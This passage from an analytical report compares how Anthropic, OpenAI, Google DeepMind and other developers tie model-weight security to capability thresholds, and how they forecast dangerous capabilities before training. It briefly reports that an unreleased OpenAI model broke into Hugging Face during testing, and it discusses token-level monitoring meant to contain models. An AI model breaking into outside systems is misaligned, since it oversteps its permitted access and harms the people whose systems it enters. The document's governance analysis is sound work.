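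The promise to match careful competitors sets a relative standard. If every rival had only SL3 security and could still argue convincingly that catastrophic risk was under control, Anthropic would not have to do better. Anthropic would also need to know how secure its rivals were, and companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since it promises to match rivals' *overall* protection, it could in principle make up for weaker weight security with better monitoring of customers, for example.

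Neither delay applies if a competitor is close behind and careless. Anthropic rewrote the policy for this situation, though it believed the situation had not yet arisen. The company could then go ahead on the basis of a marginal-risk analysis, an argument that its models add relatively little to the dangers that other developers create anyway. It would have to publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and protections, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of its own progress, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

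Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the company's risk assessments. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the assessment. This is a real check because executives can't use the marginal risk argument on their own authority. But the board and the trust approve a report that comes out every three to six months, not each training run, and a model can become worth stealing between reports.

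The appendix has a larger gap for anyone worried about theft. Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A model that could help an expert team design a new biological weapon, but couldn't automate or greatly accelerate AI research, would trigger neither promise. Anthropic recommends SL4 for such a model but plans ASL-3 or better for itself. The policy would therefore let it train the model and keep it on servers less secure than it thinks the industry needs.

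### Changes since version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, of 2 April, made it explicit that the company could pause even where the appendix did not require it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in other cases too. Anthropic described the April change as a clarification and said that it had always been free to pause. That is right, because any company may stop its own training runs. A promise to consider pausing therefore adds little, since the decision is still Anthropic's.

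The changes to the definition of "highly capable" could matter more, because the definition determines when the promises to delay take effect. Version 3.0's only test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.4 replaced it with two tests, either of which is enough. The first is whether Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times what those staff cost. The second is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

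In July Anthropic added that the second test would not be met if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them, but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady. It reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This makes sense for detecting runaway progress, but less sense as a trigger for securing model weights, because a model that does much of a laboratory's research would be well worth stealing even if the laboratory's overall progress were not accelerating.

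In May, version 3.3 had also changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It now covers models that can substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The threshold now refers to damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, whereas version 3.0 referred to damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 still recommends security of about SL4, and Anthropic itself still commits to ASL-3 or better.

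### Public goals and risk reports

Anthropic replaced the old requirements with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself on and calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records what happened to the main goal for extreme security, which was to prototype, on a small scale, how the company would work with isolated networks and tight physical protection.

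The first stage, an inventory of the parts needed and a rough analysis of cost and time, was due on 15 May 2026. On 5 May Anthropic moved the date to 30 September to free the staff for other work that it thought would do more for safety. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". In October it reported that it had broadly achieved the substance of the goal. It had built prototype environments and measured how much they reduced productivity, but had not focused on the physical controls the goal also mentioned. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

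The remark of 5 May is the clearest sign of how far the policy had moved. Anthropic was saying that powerful AI might arrive before one of the stronger defences against theft was ready. Under the strict principle this would be a reason to plan a pause, but under version 3.0 Anthropic just recorded it in a progress log. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it, and the work did go ahead, but a goal that the company can postpone ten days before its deadline doesn't restrain training.

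The other replacement is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic must describe its models' dangers and its protections against them. The first report, from February 2026, covers weight security in an appendix, where an overview and a list of notable controls fill about two of the report's more than one hundred pages. Some brevity is unavoidable because a detailed account would help thieves, but it leaves outsiders unable to check whether the weights are safe.

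Outsiders have commented more on the reports' treatment of automated research, the ability that triggers the promises to delay. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR assessed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from this source was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR, which had seen some unpublished material, did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The conclusion may still be correct, but Anthropic's judgement about whether it has reached the threshold for this ability failed to convince one of the best-informed outside reviewers.

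The second report, published in August, covers February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, two of Anthropic's four risk ratings rose, though neither went above "low". One rose because Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The gap was in ASL-3's protections against misuse, not its weight security, but it shows that a company can wrongly believe for most of a year that it meets its own standard.

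The report also describes an intrusion in April, probably the same contractor incident that other accounts place on the launch day of Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's API and used models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic contained the intrusion within 90 minutes of learning about it, which is reassuring, but it learned from an outside tip, and someone copying weights might have needed much less than two weeks.

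Zvi Mowshowitz, in his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was sceptical of these reports at first and now thinks he was wrong. Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it had no obligation to disclose, and he came away moderately more positive, provided it was not leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to admit them all. That is a good argument for the reports as a source of information, but they are not a substitute for the old rule, since a company can report honestly that its security is inadequate and go on training.

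The reports can also leave out models that are still in training. They must cover every model Anthropic has released, but since version 3.4 they must cover an unreleased model only if the company uses it internally and it adds significantly to the risks from misalignment or automated research. The reports could therefore omit an unreleased model whose particular danger was its knowledge of biology, even though its weights would already be worth stealing.

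### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

People who accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise could mean that it violated a rule while the rule was in force, or that it withdrew a rule that others had relied on.

There is little public evidence of a serious violation. In 2024 Anthropic admitted a few small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The most suspicious timing came in 2026. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it replaced the policy containing that threshold. Crossing the threshold would not have forced a security pause, because it required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had activated nine months earlier, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of misaligned models.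 However, the new policy did spare Anthropic a security pause that might have come later, when a model needed ASL-4.

The charge that Anthropic withdrew a rule is much harder to answer. Anthropic replies that the policy was always meant to be revised, that it changed the rules openly, and that it did so before reaching the levels it could not manage. All of this seems true. But the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult, and Anthropic gave it up once it expected that difficulty. If a company can rewrite its commitments whenever it foresees trouble meeting them, outsiders should read them as statements of what it currently intends.

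Some people relied on commitments like Anthropic's promise to pause. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that policies of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose the company because it was known for some responsible practice. Anyone who joined because of the promise to pause has a fair complaint, and pointing out that the document was always open to revision does little to answer it.

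Anthropic's history is also some evidence against the change. The company credits the old policy with pushing it to develop stronger safeguards, and says it implemented ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost. The firm requirement therefore worked the one time Anthropic had to meet it. The company thinks the next level, ASL-4, would have been different, and it may be right, but it abandoned the requirement without first writing down what that level would involve.

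Whether Anthropic pauses is now mostly at its own discretion. Amodei writes that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants development to slow down and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and was also setting up computing systems that would better protect model weights against theft. Amodei called the delay a proactive step and said no particular security or safety risk had prompted it.

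## Security requirements at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers

Anthropic now promises to delay training only in situations that depend on its competitors. OpenAI still has a written instruction to stop developing a model that passes its highest threshold, and Google DeepMind lists a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. These rules may be firmer than Anthropic's, depending on which capabilities trigger a security requirement, how much security is required, whether it must be in place during training or only before release, and what the developer does if it isn't ready.

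### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers three abilities: hacking, speeding up AI research, and helping people make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly worsens an existing danger of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

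In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking on a large scale. It might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. It reaches Critical if it can do either of two harder things:

- use tools to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention; or
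- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that scrutinises AI companies' safety plans, thought OpenAI's Critical thresholds for hacking and AI research sounded very high. OpenAI judged in September 2026 that its Astra model had met the hacking threshold. But a hostile state might want to steal a model well below that level, and for such models only the High requirements matter.

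For models that reach its High capability threshold, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse by customers before release. This is the right order if the concern is theft, because a model can be stolen before it is released.

Security is the only safeguard that OpenAI requires when a model reaches its High threshold for AI research. A model reaches that threshold when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving every one of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI treats the threshold partly as a warning, and by the time a model reaches it, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the large investments, including in security, that a Critical model would need.

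OpenAI's list of High security controls is about two pages long and includes layered defences, encryption, multi-factor authentication, access only for staff who need it, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call around the clock, simulated attacks and independent audits. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI does not use the RAND scale or name the attackers it expects to stop. It refers only to "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from a disgruntled contractor to a foreign intelligence service.

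AI Lab Watch guessed from the text that the controls amount to SL2 or slightly better, though OpenAI's actual security may be stronger. A company with SL2 security and one with SL4 security could both meet nearly every item on the list, because both would have encryption, audits and restricted access. They would differ in how well these controls work against a skilled attacker, and OpenAI sets no minimum for that.

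OpenAI also doesn't say that it would stop training a High model if the controls were missing. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The group's listed options are to recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions for deployment. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's security requirement therefore applies during development, but the procedure for enforcing it is mostly about release.

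### The instruction to halt at Critical

If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three areas, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework does not contain such a standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it did.

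Under a literal reading, the halt ends once OpenAI has written a standard, which is much easier than meeting it. Another passage requires protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is in development, so OpenAI needs both a written standard and working protections before it continues, though its leadership decides what is sufficient.

OpenAI also leaves "further development" undefined. The phrase could mean only more training of the same model, or it could include internal use and new models with the same ability. Anthropic was more precise in its old policy, where it said it would pause pretraining of any new model that became as capable as the one it couldn't secure. A model that has already reached Critical has weights that somebody could steal, so halting then is too late for the strict version of the principle. OpenAI partly allows for this by requiring extra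 safeguards for models it forecasts will reach Critical, but its instruction to halt applies only once a model reaches that threshold.

OpenAI had expected to replace its Preparedness Framework before reaching Critical capability, but the promised update didn't come in time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It listed stricter controls, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", but again didn't name the attackers they should stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It has a section on the safeguards required for critical capabilities, so OpenAI may consider that it has now specified its standard. But the page still links to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the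 announcement of version 2, as the company's framework.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may lower its requirements only for the ability concerned. OpenAI sets three further conditions:

- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
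- it acknowledges the change publicly;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition sets a useful minimum if the rival keeps its weights private, but it requires very little if the rival publishes them. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, for example, so almost any security at OpenAI would be more protective than Z.ai's. The first condition would then be nearly the only constraint on OpenAI. It could still be a substantial one, because the theft of an OpenAI model that was much better at hacking than GLM-5.3 would add to the overall risk, whatever people could already download.

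The clause applies at both thresholds, so a rival's carelessness could in principle lower the security OpenAI requires for a Critical model. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change publicly.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the document, which mostly dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two events had prompted the decision: Astra had been found to be possibly Critical, and during testing an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

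OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite by late November 2026, so version 2 remains the current text.

The most concrete part of OpenAI's August announcement was a monitoring system that checks every token a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It requires about 20 per cent more computing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also says that the company now believes frontier models should train without live internet access.

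These changes are an improvement because they put a checkpoint long before launch, but they mainly address containment. Monitoring a model's behavior won't detect an intruder who copies its weights with a stolen password, although disconnecting the training cluster from the internet should also make theft harder.

OpenAI later made a proposal for the whole industry, separate from the rewrite. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company wants every developer to show that it has sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. This is similar in form to the principle of restraint, but OpenAI suggests that the first threshold should prioritise whether people can monitor a model's behaviour rather than whether anyone can steal it.

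OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to meet legal requirements, and said that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks. The new document is more specific about protecting unreleased weights, listing encryption in storage and in transit, approval by more than one person, detailed logs and continuous monitoring. It also covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. However, it doesn't link stronger security to higher levels of capability. OpenAI says in it that it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, but doesn't say that it will stop training. The Preparedness Framework is therefore still stricter about restraint.

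There is some doubt about who carries out that framework. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, was still the newest on the company's own list in July. The company calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Despite the name, its level for weapons is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to OpenAI's Critical threshold. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind recommends security at or just above a particular level on the RAND scale for each threshold.

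| What the model can do | Recommended security | Google DeepMind's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help groups with low to medium resources use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to cause additional severe harm | SL2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the groups that gain most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
| Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional severe harm | SL2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can adapt, and stronger security would slow innovation |
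| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm (an exploratory threshold) | SL2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | SL3 | A thief could build more powerful models sooner, though the weights matter less without the systems around them |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could quickly reach far greater capabilities |

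Google DeepMind added its own level, SL2+, to RAND's levels. It builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and rehearsed attacks by experts. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts the new level as an improvement. Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures RAND lists for reaching them, and says its actual security may often exceed what it recommends.

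The reasoning about weapons has the same flaw as Anthropic's reason for exempting insiders, because a more skilled group could steal the model and publish or sell it.

Google DeepMind is more candid about hacking. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model with this capability, and still recommends a security level that isn't meant to stop them. Under the principle, this means it has decided that the world can tolerate those states having the capability. That may be right, since GLM-5.3 made similar skills free to download about five months after Mythos Preview, which limits what stronger security could have achieved. But the argument depends on defenders adapting faster than attackers can use what they steal, and Google DeepMind gives little evidence that they will.

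Anthropic recommends security of about SL4 for models that could help expert teams create new weapons on the scale of a pandemic, and OpenAI would halt development at a similar level of capability. Google DeepMind has no weapons threshold that high, so it would still recommend SL2+ for such a model.

### When Google DeepMind's levels apply

Google DeepMind treats protection against theft separately from protection against misuse. Once a model passes a misuse threshold, the company needs adequate safeguards against misuse only before external release, but it must meet a security condition before it will consider the model acceptable for "further development". The same security condition applies to both AI research thresholds. On paper this is stricter than OpenAI's framework, which halts development only at the Critical level.

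The exception greatly weakens Google DeepMind's security recommendation, because a model can go ahead if it has the recommended security *or* if the company "otherwise" judges its security adequate. One reason it gives for such a judgement is that its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If every rival kept a model capable of automating AI research at SL2, Google DeepMind could treat SL2 as adequate for its own, even though it recommends SL4. It could also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, and they would then no longer need protection from theft.

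Google DeepMind does not say what it would do if a model had neither the recommended security nor an adequate substitute. The rule implies that the company would not consider further development acceptable, but the framework contains no instruction to pause a training run, delete the weights or hold back a successor. The company also says it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific protections. By then the weights exist, and a complicated security measure may take a long time to build. Google DeepMind tries to get some warning by setting alert thresholds below the real ones.

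All these judgements are internal. Frontier Risk described the framework's new governance section as thin and argued that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### Whether security helps only if everyone adopts it

Google DeepMind says its recommendations will be effective only if the entire frontier AI field applies them, and "of limited social utility if not". It likewise says the field as a whole must take on SL4. In an earlier version of the framework, which AI Lab Watch quotes, Google DeepMind warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. The current version leaves open whether the company would adopt SL4 alone.

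The claim is a good one if several developers have the same capability. Suppose, again for illustration, that five do, and that each faces a 2 per cent monthly risk of theft, independent of the others. The chance that an adversary steals at least one of the five models within a year is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.02 × 12), or about 70 per cent. If one developer makes its own model impossible to steal, the chance falls only to about 62 per cent, because the adversary can still steal one of the other four.

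But if only one developer has the capability, the chance of theft is about 21 per cent, and that developer can reduce it to zero with perfect security, whatever others do. The claim is therefore wrong for a developer that is ahead of the field. Google DeepMind makes the claim most emphatically about models that could automate its research teams. Being first by even a few months might matter most for these models, and the first company to build one would have a capability that nobody else could leak.

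AI Lab Watch accepted that no company would adopt very costly security alone. It instead asked companies to say what security *would* be appropriate if they had no competitors, and to admit when they fell short of it. Google DeepMind's recommendations partly do this, as does the list Anthropic now keeps for the whole industry, but both stop at about SL4. AI Lab Watch considers SL3 or SL4 very inadequate for models that greatly accelerate AI research, because a developer whose model can be stolen immediately cannot risk slowing down for safety. It thinks most of the benefit requires SL5.

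### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

METR's December 2025 survey is the easiest way to compare the policies of the other large American developers, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions it covers, and others may have too. METR counted eight policies as having conditions for halting development, meaning that the company would stop if a worrying capability appeared before the appropriate protections were ready. Those protections need not be against theft, so the count overstates how many companies would stop because their weights were insecure.

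Meta had the most direct rule of these four. It promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the risk. But it defined its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe through hacking or through chemical or biological weapons. Because of the word "uniquely", a Meta model might not count as critical if a freely available model could already enable the same catastrophe, and Meta would then need no separate clause to excuse continuing. Meta did not cover automated AI research, for which Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend their strongest security.

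Microsoft rated its models low, medium, high or critical for their help with weapons, hacking and advanced autonomy, which includes AI research. A model was rated high if it gave an expert meaningful help with a new weapon, or gave someone with moderate skills meaningful help with a known one. It was rated critical if it helped an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or made it significantly easier for someone with few skills to use a known one. METR counts Microsoft among the companies that have set conditions for halting development.

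Amazon and xAI had conditions for stopping a release but none for stopping development. Amazon's policy covered weapons, hacking and automated AI research. It required the development team to apply safeguards after tests showed that a model had crossed a threshold, whereas the principle calls for safeguards to be in place beforehand. xAI relied more than most on numerical test scores, which outsiders can check more easily than a phrase like "meaningful help", but it said only that it "may utilize" its thresholds and procedures.

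### Chinese developers

METR found policies from twelve companies, none of them Chinese. Sixteen companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, and four more had since joined them, so a missing policy is not unusual. The absence of a policy is not evidence that Chinese developers leave their weights unprotected, since a company can guard its servers without publishing rules about it. But it leaves outsiders with no stated threshold or consequence to hold those developers to.

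If a developer publishes its model's weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, securing them against theft matters only until the release. The decision whether to publish them is more important, and a policy on theft would not settle it.

These developers still affect what American developers require of themselves. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, and Google DeepMind may judge its security by what others apply to similar models. Nearly any security will look adequate if the comparison is with a model that anyone can download.

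### The policies compared

No developer in the table clearly promises to have the required security in place before it starts training a model that would need it. OpenAI and Anthropic come closest, because some of their rules also cover models they expect to be dangerous. The rows for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI describe their policies as of December 2025.

| Developer and text | Which capability triggers it | Security required | When it applies | If the security is missing |
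|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 (April 2025) | High or Critical ability in biological and chemical weapons, hacking or AI research | High: a list of controls, with no RAND level or named attacker. Critical: no standard in the framework | During development | High: no stated halt to training. Critical: halt further development. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival is careless |
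| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework version 3.1 (April 2026) | Five thresholds covering weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | SL2+ for misuse, SL3 or SL4 for AI research | Before further development of a model that has passed a threshold | Further development is not acceptable, unless the company judges its existing security adequate |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy version 3.4 (July 2026) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; automated AI research | Its own plan: ASL-3 or better for weapons, research projects on stronger security for AI research. For the industry: about SL4 at the higher thresholds | Its promises to delay cover training and release | It promises to delay only for models that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and only if it is well ahead or its rivals are all careful |
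| Meta | Uniquely enabling a catastrophe through hacking or through chemical or biological weapons | Includes weight security | Can apply during development | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
| Microsoft | Ratings from low to critical for weapons, hacking and autonomy | Includes weight security | Can apply during development | Has conditions for halting development |
| Amazon | Crossing a threshold for weapons, hacking or automated AI research | Includes weight security | After tests show that a model has crossed the threshold | Can halt release; no condition for halting development |
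| xAI | Test scores for malicious use and loss of control | Includes weight security | Before release | Can halt release; no condition for halting development |
| Leading Chinese developers | No policy among the twelve that METR found | None published | None published | None published |

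## Knowing before a training run that it will cross a threshold

To have its security ready before training a dangerous model, a developer must know in advance that the model will be dangerous. Testing the finished model is too late, because by then it could already have been stolen. OpenAI calls for extra safeguards on models it forecasts will reach its Critical threshold, but how well such a rule works depends on how accurate the forecast is.

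A developer has three main ways to get early warning. It can extrapolate from smaller models, test checkpoints during the run, or set its alarm well below the threshold it is worried about.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

Before a large run, a developer can train a series of small models and see how they improve with size. The most regular improvement is in the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a model with p parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) trained on d tokens, researchers often write the loss as

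L = E + A/p^a + B/d^b,

where E is a floor that more training cannot remove. The small runs supply the constants. The two fractions shrink as the model and its data grow, so the developer can calculate the loss of a model it hasn't trained yet.

Even this takes care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted such a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. They needed to try 256 combinations of training settings at each size to get an accurate law, and could not find a usable one with only 4 or 16. They also warn that extrapolation compounds small errors. Their test model was only about eight times the size of the largest model they fitted.

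A bigger problem is that scaling policies define their thresholds by what a model can do, not by its loss. OpenAI wants to know whether a model can break into well-defended systems, but loss only measures how well the model predicts text. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier work showing that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. A developer could therefore predict the loss of its next model and look up what earlier models with that loss could do. But this won't work for the run that matters most for restraint, because that run will reach a loss that no earlier model has reached.

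The developer could instead extrapolate the scores on a particular test. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 ordinary benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores fell as models got better at prediction, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to use, or stayed flat and then jumped. The last pattern is the most worrying here, because small models would give no hint of the ability before it appeared. The trend also depended on details of the test. One set of common-sense questions gave a clean trend in one research group's setup and an irregular one in another's.

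More recent results are better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict scores from the records of other models' training. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula, and it worked on model families it had not been trained on. But the network needs a model's scores from earlier in training, so it is better suited to predicting the rest of a run than to deciding whether to start one. A low average error could also hide a large error on the few tasks where ability jumps.

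*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to what a developer needs. It estimates the best score that models can reach with a given amount of computing, which is more useful for security than an average because a thief will try to get the most out of a stolen model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, a simple S-shaped curve fitted closed frontier models about as well as a more flexible one. But a model's ability to answer science questions is only limited evidence that it could help build a weapon.

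All of these studies used ordinary benchmarks, and dangerous abilities may be harder to predict. Developers usually define the weapons thresholds by how much a model helps a person, and the direct way to measure that is an experiment with human participants, some of whom have the model and some of whom don't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that such studies can take months, and proposes estimating the help from a new model, U, from its benchmark scores:

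U = β₁·BM₁ + β₂·BM₂ + … + βₙ·BMₙ.

Each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and each β measures how much a change in that score has mattered in past experiments on people. The benchmarks that predict help with biology may differ from those that predict help with hacking. Using the formula would be much quicker than running a new trial, but it is a proposal, and its weights would come from experiments with older, weaker models. If the next model helps people in a new way, the formula could miss it.

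### Testing checkpoints during a run

Since forecasts are unreliable, a developer can also test the model as it trains. In 2023, Anthropic committed to such testing for large increases in scale. It also promised to forecast each model's abilities before the run, including the likelihood of reaching the next safety level. However, it described those forecasts as information for its executives and board, and attached no commitment to them.

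A raw checkpoint usually looks weaker than the finished model will be, because it hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions and use tools. Anthropic therefore planned to give each checkpoint some of that training before testing it. This makes the test more realistic, but it takes time, and the run may continue meanwhile.

The testers may also fail to bring out everything the model can do. In a reply to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team conceded that the company's tests had involved "significant under-elicitation". The employee still thought the risk was low, because the model was so far below the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have changed the conclusion. That was a reasonable defence at the time, but it gets weaker as models get closer to a threshold.

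Researchers may eventually get an earlier signal by looking inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, explains that the internal machinery for an ability sometimes forms before the ability shows up in behaviour, so monitoring the machinery would give warning in those cases. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests such forecasts but says it has not established that they work on frontier models. Most of the abilities people worry about have no known precursor. Developers also can't easily measure how often these forecasts would give false alarms, because they train one frontier model at a time and have no matching runs in which the ability never appeared. The paper suggests creating such runs on purpose, by removing the training data an ability depends on. That seems worth doing, though it would be expensive at full scale.

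### How early the alarm must go off

If a developer tests only at intervals, the model can cross a threshold between two tests. To avoid this, the developer can set the trigger below the threshold by at least as much as the model can advance before the next test.

In its 2023 and 2024 policies, Anthropic measured the interval between tests in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computing. Doubling both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the method is a fourfold increase. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 120 units of effective compute and the developer tests after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, the model falls just below the trigger at one test and training continues until the next.

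| Where the trigger sits | Largest model that doesn't set it off | Size at the next test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units, half the threshold | Just under 60 | Just under 240 | Nearly twice the threshold |
| 30 units, a quarter of the threshold | Just under 30 | Just under 120 | Barely below the threshold, with no time to test |
| 20 units, a sixth of the threshold | Just under 20 | Just under 80 | Can grow by half before crossing |

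A fourfold interval therefore needs at least a fourfold margin, and more if training continues during the tests. Anthropic chose a sixfold margin in 2023 for this reason. How much testing time the extra factor of 1.5 provides depends on how long the run has already lasted. If a run adds effective compute at a steady rate, going from 80 units to 120 takes half as long as it took to reach 80, so a month of testing would fit only if the run had already lasted at least two months.

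The margin also has to cover what people might do with the model afterwards, such as giving it better tools or more training. In general,

margin ≥ (growth between tests) × (growth during a test) × (later improvements).

If later improvements are worth a doubling of effective compute, the required margin becomes 4 × 1.5 × 2, or twelvefold.

This arithmetic assumes that the developer knows how an ability grows with effective compute. To put the trigger at a sixth of the threshold, Anthropic would still have had to forecast from a model's test scores how dangerous a model at six times the scale would be. It could not do so with confidence, and dropped the figure in October 2024.

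Anthropic's October 2024 policy kept the fourfold interval, calling for a full assessment when a model showed a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests in relevant areas, or when six months of other improvements had built up since the last full assessment. The company aimed to finish testing and decide within about a month. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. If a model scored just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than another fourfold increase until ASL-3 protections were in place. This limit was optional, but it was close to the principle of restraint because it could have held back a run before anything dangerous existed.

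The calendar limit was three months in 2023. Anthropic doubled it to six because its teams were spending their time running frequent tests instead of improving them. Better tests may well be worth a longer wait, but the calendar rule was meant to catch gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools, and Anthropic said it had no measure of how much those added. Six months is also long by recent standards, since GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview at hacking in about five months.

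The timing rules in Anthropic's policy of July 2026 no longer mention compute. Besides the regular risk reports, they require a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic finds that a model it is using internally adds significantly to the risks from misalignment or automated research. By then the weights exist and staff are using the model. METR had proposed, as a bare minimum, testing models before widespread internal use.

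### Acting when a capability can't be ruled out

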